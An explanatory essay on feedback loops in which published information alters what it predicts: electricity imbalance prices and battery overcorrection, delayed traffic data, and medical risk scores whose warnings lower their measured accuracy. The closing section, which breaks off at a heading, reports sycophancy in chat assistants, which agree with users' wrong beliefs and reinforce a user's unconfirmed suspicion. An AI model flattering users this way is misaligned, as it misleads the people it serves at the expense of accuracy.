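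A household that can run the dishwasher later responds differently, because a recent price rise is a reason to wait. Zhou, Roozbehani and colleagues (2016), in *Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets under Dynamic Consumption Models*, modelled consumers who react to the change in price since the last interval. Let ε be the ratio of how steeply production costs rise to how steeply the inconvenience of waiting rises. In the linear version of the model, the price is stable only if ε is below 1/2. Suppose the price alternates between 10 above and 10 below its normal value. Consumers then see a change of 20 each time, so they respond twice as strongly as they would to the distance from normal. In simulations, the price settled at ε = 0.48 and swung ever more widely at ε = 0.51.

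Zhou and colleagues also added a regular daily cycle in demand. Just below the limit, at ε = 0.48, the same flexible consumers reduced the resulting price variation by about 16 percent. So greater flexibility smoothed prices until it made them unstable. Consumers who also disliked departing from their usual consumption could make the market stable over a wider range.

Flexible demand can also be expensive without a growing oscillation. Kühnlenz, Nardelli and colleagues simulated a market in *Implementing Flexible Demand* (2017) in which electricity companies forecast tomorrow's consumption from past consumption and buy that amount in advance. The market publishes hourly prices based on these purchases, and automated appliances then move their consumption to the cheap hours. The forecast demand behind those prices therefore never occurs, and the companies have to correct the difference in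 a more expensive balancing market. A small number of flexible users did no harm and could even help, but total costs rose as their number grew. In the model, all customers of a company share its balancing costs equally, so a flexible household keeps its savings and passes most of the balancing costs it causes to others.

### What happened when operators published the grid's balance

Electricity companies in several European countries already receive a signal of this kind. Supply must match consumption at all times, so each company submits a schedule for every quarter-hour and pays or receives an *imbalance price* for any departure from it. The grid operator corrects the remaining imbalance by calling on reserves. A company that supplies more than it scheduled when the grid is short of power helps the operator and can earn the imbalance price. Doing this in response to published information,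 without an instruction from the operator, is called *passive balancing*.

Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026), in *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*, compared four countries for the Swedish research organisation Energiforsk. Of the four, Belgium gives companies the most information. In 2012 its grid operator, Elia, introduced a single imbalance price for each quarter-hour and began publishing the current imbalance in real time. From the middle of that year, owners of small heat-and-power plants in greenhouses adjusted their output in response to these figures, which gave the grid up to 200 megawatts of support. Elia hadn't intended this, but it later changed its contracts so that large companies could do the same. It now also publishes forecasts of the imbalance and a price that is updated every minute.

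Since 2009 Belgium has added 14 gigawatts of renewable power to a system with a peak load of about 10 gigawatts, yet its imbalances are back at their 2009 level and Elia has not needed to contract more reserves. It is hard to credit publication alone for these good results, because Germany's reserves have halved since 2008 while its wind and solar capacity grew sixfold. Germany publishes its final imbalance price more than a week after delivery and doesn't formally allow passive balancing. Tolstrup and colleagues report that researchers mostly attribute the fall in German reserves to trading that continues until five minutes before delivery, cooperation between the four German grid operators, and better weather forecasts. They also find strong signs that German companies balance passively anyway, by making their own estimates of the imbalance.

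Prices can be volatile even when no published signal is causing oscillations. In Sweden, companies see an estimate of the imbalance price only after delivery, too late to act on it. Yet after a new Nordic balancing market opened in March 2025, the standard deviation of Swedish imbalance prices rose from 54 to 147 euros. Tolstrup and colleagues attribute the change to the new market's design, a shortage of reserves in southern Sweden, and the companies' need to adapt to shorter settlement periods.

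The study identifies overcorrection as a risk of passive balancing but doesn't measure a case of it. The best evidence of it comes from the Netherlands, where passive balancing is an important part of the balancing market, according to the government gazette, Staatscourant (2022). The Dutch grid operator, TenneT, wants companies to restore the balance on their own initiative and to compete with the suppliers of reserves. Companies need to know the state of the grid to do this, so TenneT publishes every minute how much balancing energy it has activated and at what prices, with a two-minute delay (*Imbalance Pricing System*, 2022).

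These figures are already out of date when companies receive them. Suppose companies learn at 12:03 that the grid was short of power at 12:01. Hundreds of batteries start to discharge within seconds, and by 12:04 there is a surplus. But the figures published at 12:04 still describe the shortage of 12:02, so more batteries join in. When the figures show the surplus, they all start charging. TenneT is calling on reserves at the same time, which can add to the overshoot. Battery owners can see whether charging or discharging pays, but not how many others are about to respond.

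Something like this happens in quarter-hours that TenneT labels *regulation state 2*. TenneT's *Balance delta*, the page with the minute-by-minute figures, defines this state as one in which the operator activates balancing energy both upwards and downwards and the net amount doesn't move steadily in one direction. Companies that are short then pay the higher of two prices for extra power, while those with a surplus get the lower one, so a company that responded to the original shortage may lose money.

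*Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*, a proposal by the Dutch market regulator ACM to limit how quickly companies may change their output, describes overcorrection on the actual grid. According to the proposal, a growing number of very fast units respond to the published imbalance, which makes the grid flip quickly from surplus to shortage and back. The swings are large enough to affect the frequency of the European grid, and quarter-hours in state 2 have become more common. van Rooij (2025), in *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators*, likewise attributes the oscillations to many batteries suddenly using passive balancing at the same time.

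These sources report observed swings, but the explanation for them is an interpretation of the data. TenneT also joined PICASSO, a European platform that activates reserves wherever they are cheapest, and TenneT warns that this can increase the Dutch imbalance when Dutch reserves are cheap. Joining might have moved some quarter-hours into state 2. The fast reversals support the battery explanation, because a slow power station could not have produced them.

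*The Dutch Imbalance Market* (2025), a blog post by the founder of the energy company Spectral, reports that the operator, TenneT, also responded to the rise in state 2 by temporarily publishing its figures after five minutes instead of two. State 2 occurred about as often under the longer delay and later rose by 50 percent, according to the founder. TenneT went back to two minutes and began adjusting the algorithm that calls on its reserves. Spectral builds forecasting models for this market, and its account compares different periods, with no group of companies that kept the old delay. Still, the result is what one might expect from a loop with delay. Older information weakens the response only if companies decide not to act on it. If they go on acting as before, they correct an imbalance that may already have disappeared.

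Overcorrection also reduces the reward for responding. Spectral calculates what owners could have earned by switching off solar and wind farms at the right moments if they had predicted imbalance prices perfectly. Between 2023–24 and 2024–25, these potential earnings fell by 53 to 71 percent for solar and 44 to 63 percent for wind. van Rooij found that one Dutch company's passive balancing revenue from home batteries had been falling since August 2024, mainly because charging had become more expensive and partly because of state 2. Lower earnings may eventually discourage some owners and so lower the loop's gain, but this takes months, and the swings happen within minutes.

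### Old information on two roads

Drivers can overshoot even when each of them responds cautiously, because the travel times they respond to are out of date. A navigation service measures travel times from cars that have finished the journey, so the times describe the road as it was while those cars were driving. Worse congestion makes the journeys longer, so the information is older when it arrives.

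Suppose two roads lead to the same town, and traffic splits between them every five minutes. Let x be the number of extra cars on the northern road, compared with the split that would make both roads equally fast. x has been 100 for 15 minutes when a navigation service starts reporting it. In each five-minute period after that, enough drivers change roads to remove half of the imbalance they see on their screens.

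| Minutes after release | All drivers, current information | All drivers, information 15 minutes old | Half the drivers, information 15 minutes old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 12.5 | −50 | 25 |
| 30 | 1.6 | −125 | −31 |
| 45 | 0.2 | 12.5 | −33 |
| 60 | 0.0 | 150 | −6 |
| 75 | 0.0 | 44 | 12 |
| 90 | 0.0 | −156 | 11 |

When drivers have current information, the imbalance quickly disappears. If the information is 15 minutes old and drivers respond just as strongly, the roads are balanced after ten minutes, but drivers' screens still show 100 extra cars on the northern road. They keep leaving it, and after half an hour the southern road has 125 cars too many. Drivers then go back and overshoot again, and each swing is larger than the last.

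One can calculate the longest delay that such a system tolerates. If drivers adjust continuously, removing a fraction k of the imbalance they see per minute, and their information is τ minutes old, then x changes at the rate

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

At the limit of stability, the swings neither grow nor shrink. Trying x(t) = cos(ωt) in the equation shows that this requires ω = k and a delay of exactly a quarter of a full swing. The critical delay is therefore

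τ = π/(2k), or about 1.57/k

When information lags by a quarter of an oscillation cycle, drivers make their strongest correction just as the roads come back into balance, and push them out of balance again. If drivers remove a tenth of the imbalance per minute, the critical delay, beyond which oscillations grow, is 15.7 minutes. If they respond twice as fast, it falls to 7.9 minutes. The safe age of traffic information therefore depends on how fast drivers as a group respond to it, so a delay that causes no trouble while few people use a service may cause oscillations once the service becomes popular.

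In the last column of the table, only half the drivers receive the information, so they remove a quarter of the reported imbalance in each period instead of half. The traffic still overshoots, because the information is just as old, but the swings shrink. Under these assumptions, informing half the drivers prevents congestion that informing all of them would cause. If the information were current, however, informing everyone would be better, because the imbalance would disappear sooner.

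In their 2020 paper *Routing Apps May Cause Oscillatory Congestions in Traffic Networks*, Gianluca Bianchin and Fabio Pasqualetti used a more detailed traffic model to show that congestion can oscillate between routes when drivers follow an app that reacts to it. They also presented highway data. Congestion that alternates between real highways is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish that apps are the cause, because accidents and waves of commuters can also make one road fill as another empties. Separating these causes would require changing what the app shows, or comparing similar days with different levels of app use.

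The two-road calculation leaves out much of what drivers do. Some know the roads and distrust the app, while others stay on their road because they expect everyone else to take the other one. A jam also takes time to clear after the extra cars stop arriving, which adds to the delay. The calculation can show which combinations of gain and delay are dangerous, but not how often real traffic reaches them.

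### Slowing, hiding or predicting the response

The most direct remedy is to make each message or response smaller. In the unstable market with b = 1.2, suppose the operator moves the price only halfway to the newly calculated one. From 50, the calculated price is 40, so the operator publishes 45. The next prices are 45.5 and 45.45, and the market has settled. Averaging the current and calculated prices lowers the gain enough to remove the instability, although consumers are as responsive as before.

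Averaging makes the published price temporarily wrong. When a power station fails, electricity is scarce at once, but consumers see only half of the price increase in the first interval. Somebody also has to cover the difference between what generators charge and what consumers pay. Averaging works less reliably when the market isn't linear. Roozbehani and colleagues let the operator forecast demand from several past intervals instead of one. In their simulations, this couldn't stabilise the market from every starting point once the maximum relative elasticity exceeded 1.05, but it could hold the market steady against small disturbances up to a value of about 3.

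Operators can also slow down the machines that respond. The Dutch proposal would limit how fast companies can change their output, and Tolstrup and colleagues report that Elia is considering similar limits for batteries. Belgian batteries can wait until the last minutes of a quarter-hour, when the price is easier to predict, and then discharge at high power. This may produce the right amount of energy over the quarter-hour but cause a large surplus of power in its final minutes. A speed limit would prevent these bursts, but it would also stop batteries from responding quickly when the grid needs them to.

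Responses can be spread out at random instead. If each household has a one-half chance of reacting to a new price in each interval, and otherwise continues as before, the total response in the linear market is the same as when the operator moves the price halfway. The households that react can still do so at full speed. But half of the households are always acting on an older price, so some will run their washing machines when electricity is expensive. Random timing also works only if most devices follow the rule, and owners who can make money by reacting first have a reason to ignore it.

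Informing only some drivers lowers the gain in a similar way, but it may be unfair. In the two-road example, drivers with the service may save time, while those without it have no way to avoid the congested road. A navigation company could give each driver the information on randomly chosen days, so that everyone benefits equally over time. But it can't control what competing services show. If three companies each inform half of their customers, but most drivers check two apps, the share of informed drivers will be much higher than any company intended.

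Hiding information from everyone would break the loop only if people had no other source, and electricity companies with good forecasting models can estimate the imbalance themselves, as the German experience suggests. Small companies depend on what the operator publishes, and Tolstrup and colleagues warn that without timely information, only large companies may be able to help the grid. European rules also require operators to publish the system balance within 30 minutes, so they can delay the figures but can't keep them secret. If the operator instead publishes less detail, such as only "shortage" or "surplus", a company can't tell whether the grid needs one more battery or a thousand.

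People can still act freely on a forecast that accounts for their response. Elia plans to publish forecasts of the imbalance price, partly to avoid oscillations, and to develop a tool for choosing how many reserves to activate that takes companies' expected reactions into account. For the market with b = 1.2, a forecast that accounts for the response would be the consistent price of 45.5. The operator calculates it from the expected response rather than from the last interval's demand, so a mistake in one interval doesn't automatically grow in the next. High gain still amplifies mistakes, though. If the operator publishes a price that is 1 too high, demand lowers the actual price by 1.2, and the forecast misses by 2.2.

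Records from before release don't show the batteries' response, and what the operator learns later can become outdated. A company that doubles its number of batteries or alters their control software changes the response from one day to the next. Competing battery companies may also start to anticipate the operator's correction.

The operator needs to predict less if flexible customers state their plans before it sets the price. Kühnlenz and colleagues propose that electricity companies submit several possible demand patterns for the next day, such as one with cars charging at midnight and another with cars charging at four in the morning. The market selects one pattern and the company has to follow it, so the price reflects flexible demand from the start. Some European power exchanges already accept such bids, known as exclusive groups. But a company can promise to follow a pattern only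 if it can control its customers' appliances or give the customers a strong enough reason to cooperate.

Battery owners can make a similar commitment by selling reserves to the grid operator. They then follow its instructions instead of estimating what the grid needs from figures that are two minutes old. In van Rooij's simulations of one company's home batteries, the best strategy for selling reserves earned more than passive balancing throughout the period from January 2024 to March 2025. The simulations simplify the bidding process, and they don't show how prices would change if many other owners did the same. Participation also requires contracts and technical approval, which can cost too much for small owners. Belgium therefore requires plants above 25 megawatts to offer their flexibility directly to the operator, but lets smaller ones choose between selling reserves and responding to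 the published price.

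## Why measured accuracy misleads after medical warnings are released

A doctor who treats a patient because of a warning often never learns whether the patient needed the treatment. If the patient stays well, the warning may have been wrong, or the treatment may have worked. A battery owner who responds to an outdated figure, by contrast, finds out within the hour that the response lost money.

Such a warning comes from a *risk score*, a model that estimates each patient's chance of some event, such as death within 90 days, from measurements like blood pressure and laboratory results. Its builders fit it to the records of past patients, so it estimates the risk under the care those patients received. After release, a doctor or nurse sees the estimate and may order more tests, move the patient to intensive care, or conclude that further treatment is pointless. Analysts who later check the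 score against the hospital's records therefore compare predicted risk under the old care with outcomes under the new care. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe this as a particularly difficult case of models going out of date.

### One thousand patients, three responses

Suppose a score gives 200 of 1,000 patients a 40 percent risk of cardiac arrest and the other 800 a 5 percent risk, and the hospital sends a warning about each of the 200. If the score is right and nobody responds to the warnings, 80 flagged patients and 40 unflagged ones have an arrest, 120 in all.

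Analysts usually judge such a score by four measures. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. This score is well calibrated because 40 percent of the patients with a predicted risk of 40 percent have an arrest, as do 5 percent of those with a predicted risk of 5 percent. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the event, here 80 out of 200, or 40 percent. *Sensitivity* is the share of all events that happen to flagged patients, here 80 out of 120, or 67 percent. *Discrimination* is how well the score separates patients who have the event from those who don't, and is usually measured by the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as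 half. It is 0.77 for this score, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for perfect separation.

Now suppose doctors respond to every warning with a treatment that halves the risk. Only 40 of the flagged patients have an arrest, so the warnings have prevented 40 arrests. But the positive predictive value falls to 20 percent, and sensitivity falls to 50 percent because the 40 arrests among unflagged patients now make up half of the total.

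Suppose instead that doctors take the warning as a sign that a patient is beyond help and withdraw care. The flagged patients' risk rises to 60 percent, another 40 people have an arrest, and the score's predictive value, sensitivity and AUC all improve.

| | Nobody responds | Treatment halves the flagged patients' risk | Withdrawing care raises it to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events among 200 flagged patients | 80 | 40 | 120 |
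| Events among 800 unflagged patients | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% | 75% |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

If the treatment worked even better and lowered the flagged patients' risk to 5 percent, the same as everyone else's, the warnings would prevent 70 arrests. The AUC would then be 0.5, and the score would look no better than random guessing.

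The score is miscalibrated in the second and third columns, where patients with a predicted risk of 40 percent have an actual risk of 20 or 60 percent. As with the electricity forecast, the error alone doesn't show its cause. Suppose staff at a second hospital ignore the warnings, and its flagged patients have a risk of only 20 percent because they are younger than the patients in the training data. Its outcome records would be identical to those of the first hospital, where treatment halved the risk. But the second hospital should correct or replace the score, while the first should keep it.

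The *negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged patients who don't have the event, is more robust. It is 95 percent in every column of the table. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proves that treatment doesn't change it if the score affects care only through its warnings. This condition could fail on a busy ward, where nurses who spend more time with flagged patients have less time for the others.

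Ansari and colleagues also simulated how much the other measures can be distorted. They started from a published model and its patient records. When the model flagged an untreated patient, they changed the record to "treated" with some probability, and if that patient had suffered the event, they erased the event with another probability. The model stayed the same, but its AUC fell substantially as both probabilities approached 1. In further simulations, when the probability of treatment had risen by 0.16, measured sensitivity was about 40 percent too low and positive predictive value about 65 percent too low. The simulations assume that treatment works, so they don't show how far the measures have fallen in any actual hospital.

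This argument could also be used to excuse a poor model. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites an evaluation of a widely used commercial model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 38,455 hospital stays, the model had an AUC of 0.63 and a sensitivity of 33 percent. Its seller might suggest that successful treatment removed many correctly predicted cases from the data. But the model missed 67 cases for every 33 it flagged, and treating flagged patients doesn't create missed cases. If its true sensitivity had been 67 percent, it would have flagged 134 cases for every 67 it missed, and treatment would have prevented about 100 of those 134. That seems unlikely, even if doctors saw and acted on every warning.

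### Harmful scores that keep their discrimination

Doctors may have good reasons to give less treatment to patients with a poor prognosis, such as severe side effects or a shortage of ventilators. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients who are unlikely to benefit. The paper also presents a hypothetical case in which this reasoning goes wrong.

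A medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those with the longest expected survival, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so under the new policy they get no radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre now gives radiotherapy only to patients it doesn't help.

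Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast ones survive for six months, and the model's AUC is 0.65. Under the new policy, 70 patients with slow tumours still survive but only 20 with fast ones do, and the AUC rises to 0.75. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the release had gone well.

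van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC after release is at least as high as before, and *harmful* if some group of patients has worse outcomes than under the old policy. Their main result is that a model can be both, and they work out when this happens under these assumptions:

- The model sorts patients into two groups by a single yes-or-no feature, which doctors previously ignored.
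- Before release, doctors treated either everyone or no one. After release, they treat only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold.
- The proportion of patients in each group stays the same.
- In each group, some patients have the outcome and some don't, both before and after release.

Under these assumptions, if the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, the model is always self-fulfilling. If it makes the outcome less likely in both, the AUC always falls.

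The reason is visible in the formula for the AUC of a score with two values:

AUC = 1/2 + (share of patients with the outcome who have the high score − share of patients without it who have the high score)/2

The AUC therefore rises if the outcome becomes more common among patients with the high score or less common among those with the low score. Suppose the outcome is survival, the treatment helps everyone to some degree, and the new policy is to treat only patients with the high score. If doctors used to treat everyone, the policy harms low-score patients by taking away their treatment, and the AUC rises because fewer of them survive. The AUC also rises if doctors used to treat no one, but in that case because the policy helps more high-score patients survive.

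When the predicted outcome is bad, such as a heart attack, doctors treat the high-risk group, and an effective treatment makes the outcome less common. The model's AUC then falls whether its release helped or harmed patients.

| Before release, doctors treated | After release, they treat only | What changes if the treatment works | AUC | Effect of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | patients likely to survive | fewer of the others survive | rises | harm |
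| no one | patients likely to survive | more of them survive | rises | benefit |
| everyone | patients at high risk | more of the others have the event | falls | harm |
| no one | patients at high risk | fewer of them have the event | falls | benefit |

If the treatment does more harm than good, both the change in AUC and the effect on patients reverse in every row. Someone who knows the old policy and the purpose of the score could therefore tell from the change in AUC whether the release did harm, if the assumptions hold. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest this check for models that hospitals released without proper testing, but don't recommend it for new ones. For new models, they prefer a trial that gives the score to randomly chosen clinicians and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients.

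A model can harm patients after release whether its AUC on old records was excellent or poor. Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the AUC before and after release for many combinations of treatment effect and patient mix. They found harmful self-fulfilling models even when treatment effects were not extreme and did not differ greatly between the two groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse. These calculations used artificial data, so they don't show how common such models are in hospitals.

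A second theorem shows that if a model is well calibrated on the old records and still well calibrated after release, then for each group of patients either the treatment hasn't changed or the change made no difference to the outcome. This is because the predicted risk in each group must equal the event rate both before and after release, so the two rates are the same. van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions. This seems too strong, because a treatment has drawbacks besides its effect on the predicted outcome. In the radiotherapy example, the centre could have used the same model to stop treating patients with slow-growing tumours. Survival would have stayed at 70 and 40 and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects.

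The assumption that doctors treated everyone or no one before release is the hardest to accept. Doctors normally decide case by case, and their judgement already reflects much of what goes into a score. If they had already been withholding radiotherapy from half of the patients with fast-growing tumours, releasing the model would do less harm and raise the AUC by less. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such mixed policies, and scores with more than two values, to later work. Even in these cases, whenever doctors take an effective treatment away from the patients with the worst predictions, those predictions become more likely to come true.

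### Scores in intensive care

Intensive care units suit risk scores because they have a lot of data and many deaths to predict. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that feedback is also hard to avoid there, because staff use a score to change what happens to the patient. Van Amsterdam is a co-author, so the analysis is not independent of the theorems. The paper contains no patient data and explains the problem with two invented cases.

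Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, is expensive and can cause serious complications. In one case, a hospital therefore doesn't offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. For a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, a model predicts 9 percent. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, which appears to confirm the prediction. Since similar patients no longer receive ECMO, the hospital also can't tell whether better machines have improved their chances. A later version of the model, refitted to these deaths, predicts a 0 percent chance of survival.

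Balcarcel and colleagues trace the error to the assumption that a patient's risk shows how much the patient would gain from treatment. For a patient with end-stage heart failure who can't have a heart transplant, a high risk of death may well mean that ECMO is futile. A stem-cell transplant patient may have the same risk and still benefit. Suppose the stem-cell transplant patient has a 9 percent chance of survival with ECMO and none without it, while another patient has a 60 percent chance with ECMO and 55 percent without. A hospital with one free machine would save more lives on average by giving it to the stem-cell transplant patient, although the other patient is far more likely to survive. A model that predicts only survival can't identify who would benefit more, even if all its predictions are correct.

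For example, a model warns that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure stays normal. When the hospital evaluates the model, it finds many warnings that weren't followed by the predicted drop. Staff may then lose confidence in the model and stop using it, even though it was helping them prevent harm. Balcarcel and colleagues note that models whose warnings lead to the most effective treatments may end up with the lowest measured accuracy. They suggest recording how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations, because when staff act on most warnings, more of the apparent errors may be drops that treatment prevented.

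### What hospitals have measured

Most of the evidence that released warnings distort measured accuracy comes from proofs, invented cases and simulations, but a large randomised trial in Taiwan makes it possible to check this on real patients. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a model that estimates the risk of death from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The trial included 15,965 patients and 39 physicians. Physicians received the model's report for patients in the intervention group, along with a warning if the risk score was at or above the 95th percentile. These warnings arrived by text message within minutes, according to the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023). The model also scored patients in the control group, but their physicians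 received no warnings.

Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of the intervention group and 4.3 percent of the control group had died. The difference came mainly from the high-risk patients, who received more intensive care if their physicians had been warned. The news summary *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives* reports that 16 percent of high-risk patients died in the intervention group and 23 percent in the control group.

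These figures also show how the warnings changed the model's measured accuracy, although the trial did not set out to compare accuracy. The positive predictive value for death was 23 percent without warnings and 16 percent with them. The model flagged 8.6 percent of the control group and 8.9 percent of the intervention group. For every 10,000 control patients, it therefore flagged about 198 of the 430 who died, a sensitivity of 46 percent. For every 10,000 intervention patients, it flagged about 142 of the 360 who died, a sensitivity of 40 percent. Both measures fell, as the thousand-patient example suggests. An analyst who saw only the intervention group would think the model had lost almost a third of its predictive value, though the same model was running in both groups.

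Randomisation makes ordinary drift an unlikely explanation, since both groups came from the same hospitals in the same period. The fall in sensitivity is less certain than the fall in predictive value, because it depends on rounded percentages and could be due to chance. It is also unclear how the warnings saved lives. Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, calls this the trial's main limitation and notes that the high-risk patients died of many causes besides heart disease. Because the trial randomised individual patients, the same physician could have patients in both groups and might have become more alert to danger signs in all of them. That would make the measured difference smaller than the true effect. Several of the researchers may profit from sales of the algorithm outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

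*A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* describes a model that a hospital released in May 2020 to predict which patients would avoid serious deterioration for the next 96 hours. Clinicians saw its predictions in the electronic record. In the first ten days, 44.0 percent of 445 patients had an adverse event, compared with 51.6 percent in the earlier records, and the AUC was 0.868, down from 0.951. Successful warnings could produce both declines, but outcomes at the hospital had already been improving, and there was no control group to separate the model's effect from that trend. Although the AUC fell, the share of patients marked as safe who did avoid deterioration rose from 90 to 93.3 percent. That could happen simply because fewer patients were deteriorating, whatever the reason.

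Other hospitals have reported better outcomes without showing what happened to the model's accuracy. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 sepsis patients in two San Diego emergency departments before and after nurses began receiving warnings from the COMPOSER model. Deaths in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative reduction of 17 percent. The comparison covers 705 days before release but only 145 days after it, and other changes in care may have contributed to the fall. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers models that warn when patients are deteriorating, found a moderate or serious risk of bias in every group of impact studies it assessed. Hospitals had often introduced staff training and new care protocols together with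 the model, and no trial separated the effects of these changes from the model's.

No comparable trial exists for harmful self-fulfilling scores, and some routine checks could not detect such a score. *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model to predict 60-day end-of-life* describes a model that estimates which newly admitted patients will die within 60 days. Before release, clinicians chose a threshold at which three out of four flagged patients were expected to die within that time. After release, the hospitals collected outcomes only for flagged patients, so they could calculate the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity. If the prediction had led doctors to give some flagged patients less life-prolonging treatment, and those patients had died sooner, the predictive value would have risen and the model would have met its target more easily. There is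 no evidence that this happened. The hospitals had also run the model for a while without showing its predictions to clinicians, and deaths from that period would have been a better measure of its accuracy.

### When clinicians ignore the warnings

Clinicians dismiss many warnings, which may weaken the feedback loop or even prevent it. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviews what happened when hospitals used such models. In one study at two Duke University hospitals, a system based on the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, produced 175,357 warnings, and nurses ignored 86 percent of them. Some patients set off more than 100 in a day. Other studies found that staff overrode between 49 and 96 percent of warnings. Even staff who want to act on a warning may be unable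 to help. When Duke used a model to predict which patients would return after discharge, case managers could intervene for only about a quarter of those it flagged.

The feedback loop weakens when doctors ignore warnings. If doctors in the thousand-patient example acted on only 14 percent of the warnings, each time halving the patient's risk, the positive predictive value would fall from 40 to 37 percent and sensitivity from 67 to 65 percent. With 200 flagged patients, these drops would be too small to distinguish from chance. Measured accuracy would be a fair guide to the model's true accuracy, but the warnings would prevent only about 6 arrests instead of 40.

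Real trials have found effects this weak. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a randomised trial of a model that detects hearts pumping too little blood with each beat. An ultrasound scan of the heart, the obvious response to a warning, was done for 17.1 percent of patients in the intervention group and 17.3 percent in the control group. Deaths did not differ significantly between the groups. The Duke warnings also did not measurably reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. The estimated reduction in risk was 6 percent at one hospital and 10 percent at the other, but the uncertainty was large enough to include both no effect and a reduction of more than 15 percent.

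Counting ignored warnings can make the feedback loop look weaker than it is. A nurse who acts on the first warning about a patient and dismisses the next nineteen has ignored 95 percent of them, but the patient's treatment has changed. A nurse might also close the message on the screen, then check on the patient. But an accepted warning changes nothing if the doctor was about to start the treatment anyway. Measured accuracy depends on the share of patients whose treatment changes because of the score, which click counts don't measure.

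Response rates also vary widely between systems. COMPOSER sent each nurse fewer than two warnings a month. Amusa and colleagues report that nurses promptly acknowledged nearly all of them and usually accepted them. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that at five hospitals using TREWS, another sepsis system, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose warning a clinician confirmed within three hours. That difference may overstate the benefit of responding, because clinicians chose which warnings to confirm quickly.

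A hospital that responds better to warnings can therefore make a model seem to get worse. Suppose the hospital in the example sends fewer unnecessary warnings about the same 200 patients and trains its staff, so that they act on 80 percent of the warnings instead of 14 percent. The positive predictive value falls from 37 to 24 percent, and a manager who monitors only that figure might switch the model off even though it has begun to prevent arrests.

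Clinicians' habit of ignoring warnings offers less protection when a score decides who is eligible for treatment. If a hospital's protocol excludes every patient whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent, the exclusion applies without anyone responding to a message. Doctors may still make exceptions, but each one takes more effort than the single click needed to ignore a pop-up message.

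## How a chat assistant's replies shape the next prompts

The person who writes a chat assistant's next prompt has just read its last reply. A hospital's risk score instead takes its inputs from blood tests and monitors, whose readings staff can change only by treating the patient.

Assistants such as ChatGPT run on a *language model*, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces a reply to a user's message, or *prompt*. Each time the user writes, the model computes its next reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. This text is the model's *context*.

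Suppose a man asks whether a colleague is taking credit for his work, and the assistant replies that the signs he describes are worrying. This makes him surer, so he next asks how to confront her. His question assumes the suspicion is true, and the assistant gives him advice on confronting her. If the first reply had suggested an innocent explanation, he might have asked something else. This effect of a reply on the next prompt is input feedback, and it takes a minute or two and no retraining. The first reply also stays in the context, so it can influence later replies directly, even if he ignored it.

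### Fixed prompts and live users

Engineers often test an assistant on a fixed list of prompts and score each reply. The test is open-loop because the model's replies can't change later prompts. It can still measure how strongly a reply depends on the prompt. For example, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites an experiment in which users' prompts stated a wrong belief, and models from seven families agreed with it 63.7 percent of the time on average. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy *sycophancy*. But the feedback loop also depends on how strongly the user's next prompt depends on the reply, which a test with fixed prompts can't measure.

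Longer scripts don't solve the problem. *SimulatorArena* (2025) notes that well-known tests of multi-turn conversation use prewritten user messages, which make the conversations shallow and unnatural. Replaying a real conversation fails for a similar reason. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that a recorded answer such as "that one" stops making sense once the new assistant asks a different question from the old one. To test the loop, engineers need a real or simulated user who can react to the assistant's replies.

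### How agreement can compound

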